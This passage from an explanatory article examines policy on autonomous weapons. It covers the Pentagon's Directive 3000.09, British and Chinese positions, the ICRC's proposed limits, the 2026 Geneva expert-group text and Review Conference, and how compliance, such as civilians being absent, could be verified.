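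Whether a weapon meets this definition depends partly on who else is near the target. Some missiles lock on only after launch, when their seekers switch on. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen target. A missile fired at a lone destroyer in open water could meet that condition, but the same missile might not in a crowded strait, where its seeker could find several ships and select one.

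Every weapon that the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this phrase as unclear. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive explains that it intentionally omits the words "human in the loop". On this reading, appropriate judgement means that a person makes an informed decision before the use of force. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

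The former official gives the example of a future missile in an air battle where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile uses software to find an aircraft and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. The former official considers this enough human judgement, because pilots already fire radar-guided missiles on the same basis. The comparison is fair if the new missile searches about the same amount of sky as the old one, for about the same time. If it could circle for two hours, the decision to launch might be two hours old when the missile selects its target.

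The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fits the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. A jammed drone cannot get instructions, so it would have to stop, even if its permission under Carey's map expired just before it reached a tank, provided the commander meant the expiry time as a firm limit.

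But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A search of one square kilometre for ten minutes could comply, and so could a search of a whole province for ten days, if that is what the commander intends. The directive also doesn't require civilians to be absent. Officials who review a weapon have to verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", in line with what the commander and operator intend.

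### Reviews and exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The officials check, among other things, that testers have planned for an enemy who fights back and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the weapon's software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs a new review. For example, an armed submersible approved for the deep ocean would need one before the armed forces could send it into a shipping lane. The rule is a sensible way to handle weapons that leave the places they were built for, but it relies on officials admitting that a change is substantial.

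One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at "materiel", meaning equipment. Phalanx qualifies, but a robotic gun that shot people approaching a border would not, because a person isn't equipment.

The directive's second exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Unlike the first, it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. The equipment these weapons target can have people in it. On a plain reading, a supervised robot boat could fire on a crewed speedboat to protect itself without a senior official having had to review the weapon first. The law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply. But the best reason for letting a ship's gun fire by itself is that sailors may otherwise die, and that reason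 does not apply to a boat without a crew.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, so the main American policy on autonomous weapons would not apply to a mine like CAPTOR or to malware like NotPetya, both of which attack with the human out of the loop.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, provides some evidence of how closely developers follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. It covered ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project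 continuously after deployment. The directive requires senior officials to verify that monitoring is in place before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding.

The survey covered only ten projects, some of which were at an early stage and some of which only process information, so it doesn't show that any weapon broke the directive. The staffing figures are more worrying. The division that helps teach developers about the principles was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the watchdog thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

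### The update ordered in June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed by the end of September, but no new version appears to have been public by early December. Vincent reports that the 30 November memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command sets dates for guidance on robotics careers and for talks with Congress, but she does not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may have approved one without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

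The memorandum says little about what should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. Taken literally, that definition would rule out any drone that attacks after jamming has cut its link to the operator. The Pentagon could accept that consequence, but given how much the administration wants autonomous weapons, it seems more likely to treat a decision before launch as sufficient control.

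The definitions may change too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more limited update because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Congress could go further by putting limits into law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

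### Britain and China

Britain's policy resembles the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in 2022, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. A captain who writes careful rules for Aegis and then lets it fire would probably satisfy this policy.

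British ministers have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because British doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's broader intentions. Under that definition, a drone that finds and destroys tanks by itself would count as automated, not autonomous.

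China's definition is narrow in a different way. In a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons that states should prohibit, while accepting autonomous weapons that stay under human control.

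If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would probably fall outside the ban as well, since it searched for a particular kind of object. No commander wants a machine that attacks everything and cannot be stopped, so China can support a ban without giving up any weapon an army would want.

The two governments differ more over treaties. Britain has argued that existing law is enough, while China has said it would support a binding agreement under the right conditions. Neither paper sets a maximum time or area for an autonomous attack, or requires as a general rule that no civilians be present. Both predate most of the drone warfare in Ukraine, so the policies may have changed in practice.

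### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed much stricter rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose behavior users cannot adequately foresee or explain. An example would be a drone that keeps learning in flight and changes what it treats as a target. The second is weapons that target people directly.

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, but only against objects that are military by nature and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Users would have to limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. A person would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off in time.

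Under the ICRC's conditions, a ship far from other traffic could still set Phalanx to fire at incoming missiles. South Korea could not let its border guns shoot people automatically, even in an empty strip of land. An army could send a drone to look for tanks in a checked stretch of desert for half an hour, but not for pickup trucks in a town. If jamming prevented anyone from supervising the drone or switching it off, it would not meet the conditions even in the desert. This is the ICRC's sharpest disagreement with armies that want autonomy because of jamming.

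In a paper for the last session of the Geneva expert group, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep what was already in the group's draft. It also asked them to add two rules that the draft evidently lacked: the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

### The text adopted in Geneva

The group's task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026). "Elements" are parts of a possible agreement, and leaving its nature open let states agree on the content before deciding whether it would bind them. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the chair later told diplomats that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

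The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced an agreement by 128 states. The convention has 128 parties, and consensus means that none of them objected, not that each government wanted the text.

The American and Russian delegations had several safeguards removed near the end of the talks, before consensus was reached, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. One would have required a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike. Others would have required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a further passage dealt with ethics. Such late changes were possible because, as the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS stated, nothing had reached consensus "until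 everything has reached consensus". One government could therefore reopen a clause that all the others had accepted.

The group had already agreed on some limits in its 2023 report, which it also adopted by consensus. The table compares the ICRC's proposals with that report, the August 2026 draft and the removals reported in September.

| ICRC proposal | Expert group |
|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation in 2026 |
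| Ban weapons that target people | Had no such ban in the August 2026 draft |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Had no such rule in the August 2026 draft; asked states in 2023 to limit target types "when necessary" |
| Limit duration, area and scale | Asked states to do so in 2023, "when necessary" |
| Use only where there are no civilians | Did not ask for this in 2023 |
| Require supervision and a way to switch off | Used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its drafts; removed human verification of AI-selected targets in 2026 |

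The two sides are closest to agreement on limits on duration, area and scale, where the phrase "when necessary" lets each state decide whether a limit is needed. They disagree most about the rules that would keep the weapons away from people.

The removal of "reliably" is odd, because the June memorandum requires American military AI to be reliable and defines the word. The most likely explanation is that the US government accepts the standard for itself but does not want other governments to judge its compliance. Removing the two words does not make unpredictable weapons lawful. If nobody can foresee whether a weapon will attack soldiers or a market, using it near the market is very likely already unlawful.

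The legal status of the remaining safeguards also matters. The March draft described one group of measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes deleting that phrase because the campaign wanted the measures themselves to become legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes the draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. Nearly every government can accept that statement because it does not specify how much a responsible person has to know before launching a weapon.

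### The Review Conference and the vote in New York

The parties to the convention then met for a week in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the result, and advocacy groups blamed Russia most.

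The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Anews reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, for example as a new protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

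Nakamitsu has a point, because the group can now work on an actual instrument and has a deadline. But the conference postponed the decision that mattered most to both sides. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The same governments will face that decision in 2028, when any of them will still be able to block agreement.

Support for a treaty is growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the 128 parties, but a majority has no special weight under a consensus rule.

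Shortly before the conference, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but the vote shows that supporters could pursue the issue outside Geneva. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after talks under the same convention disappointed them.

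A treaty made this way could be stricter, but the armies that matter most might stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Its supporters argue that it still reduced the use of mines by making them disreputable. But in 2025, after years of keeping to the treaty, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. An army would also most want to loosen a rule on autonomous weapons when it faced a serious threat.

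### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that the law already covers these weapons. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to a drone as they do to a rifle. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also requires its parties to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of these weapons.

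The ICRC agrees that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons, but lawyers can disagree about what the law demands in detail. Suppose a commander wants a drone to search 100 square kilometres for tanks over three hours. The commander must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians. One lawyer might accept a survey of the area that morning, while another might insist on live video until the strike. Both can cite the same treaty. Governments rarely publish their weapons reviews, so outsiders may never learn which view an army took.

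A new treaty could settle the matter with a fixed time limit, such as 30 minutes. Opponents could fairly reply that three hours over a desert may be safer than three minutes over a town. If the treaty instead required a time limit suited to the circumstances, lawyers would still have to work out what that limit was in each case.

Numerical limits can still be useful. The one-hour limit on drifting mines is arbitrary, and a mine can sink a ferry in its first ten minutes, but the rule is clear and engineers can build mines that comply.

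The other argument for new rules concerns responsibility. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in a way nobody expected, the state may owe compensation, but perhaps nobody has committed a crime. If a treaty required a recent check of the area, investigators could ask the simpler question of whether anyone made the check. The treaty would not help if the commander had made the check and the bus arrived afterwards.

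### Could anyone verify that civilians were absent?

A rule that civilians must be absent has to specify whether it applies at launch or at impact. In the illustrative cell, people enter at random once every ten hours on average. If a commander confirms that the cell is empty and the drone strikes 30 minutes later, the chance that somebody has entered is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. If the rule applies at launch, she can obey it every time, and people will still be in the cell in about five of every 100 such attacks. If it applies at impact, she can't know whether she is obeying it unless someone is watching the cell and can call off the drone.

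Outsiders have a harder task because satellite pictures may show houses and roads but rarely show who was there at a particular time. Inspecting the weapons beforehand would not help much either, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing its appearance.

Some of the ICRC's other limits are easier to check than the absence of civilians, because the weapon itself can contain evidence of them. An inspector can measure a drone's battery and fuel, which cap its flight time and range. Wreckage can contain evidence of the target profile, as it reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia.

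Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested a partial solution in 2013. Armies would keep records of their attacks and give an international body a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The army could keep the record secret, but if it later had to hand the record over, inspectors could use the hash to tell whether anyone had altered it.

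This could work for a rule that people must be absent from the area at launch. The record would contain the latest pictures of the area, the time of the check, the boundary and the target profile. Because all of these exist before the drone takes off, the record would survive even if the drone lost its link and destroyed itself in the attack.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of reading every file. If an army had broken the rule in 5 per cent of its attacks, a sample of 20 records would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one violation, and a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the records are honest and complete and that a violation is visible in the file. A hash can prove that nobody changed a picture later, but not that the picture showed the right place. An army could also leave its worst attacks out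 of the records.

Outside inspectors could more easily notice missing records if they could reach the site and compare the wreckage with the army's files. They could not do that in a kill zone too dangerous to enter, or in occupied territory if the occupier keeps them out. The army would also have to agree to open its files, and the Pentagon has not yet published even its findings on the school in Minab.
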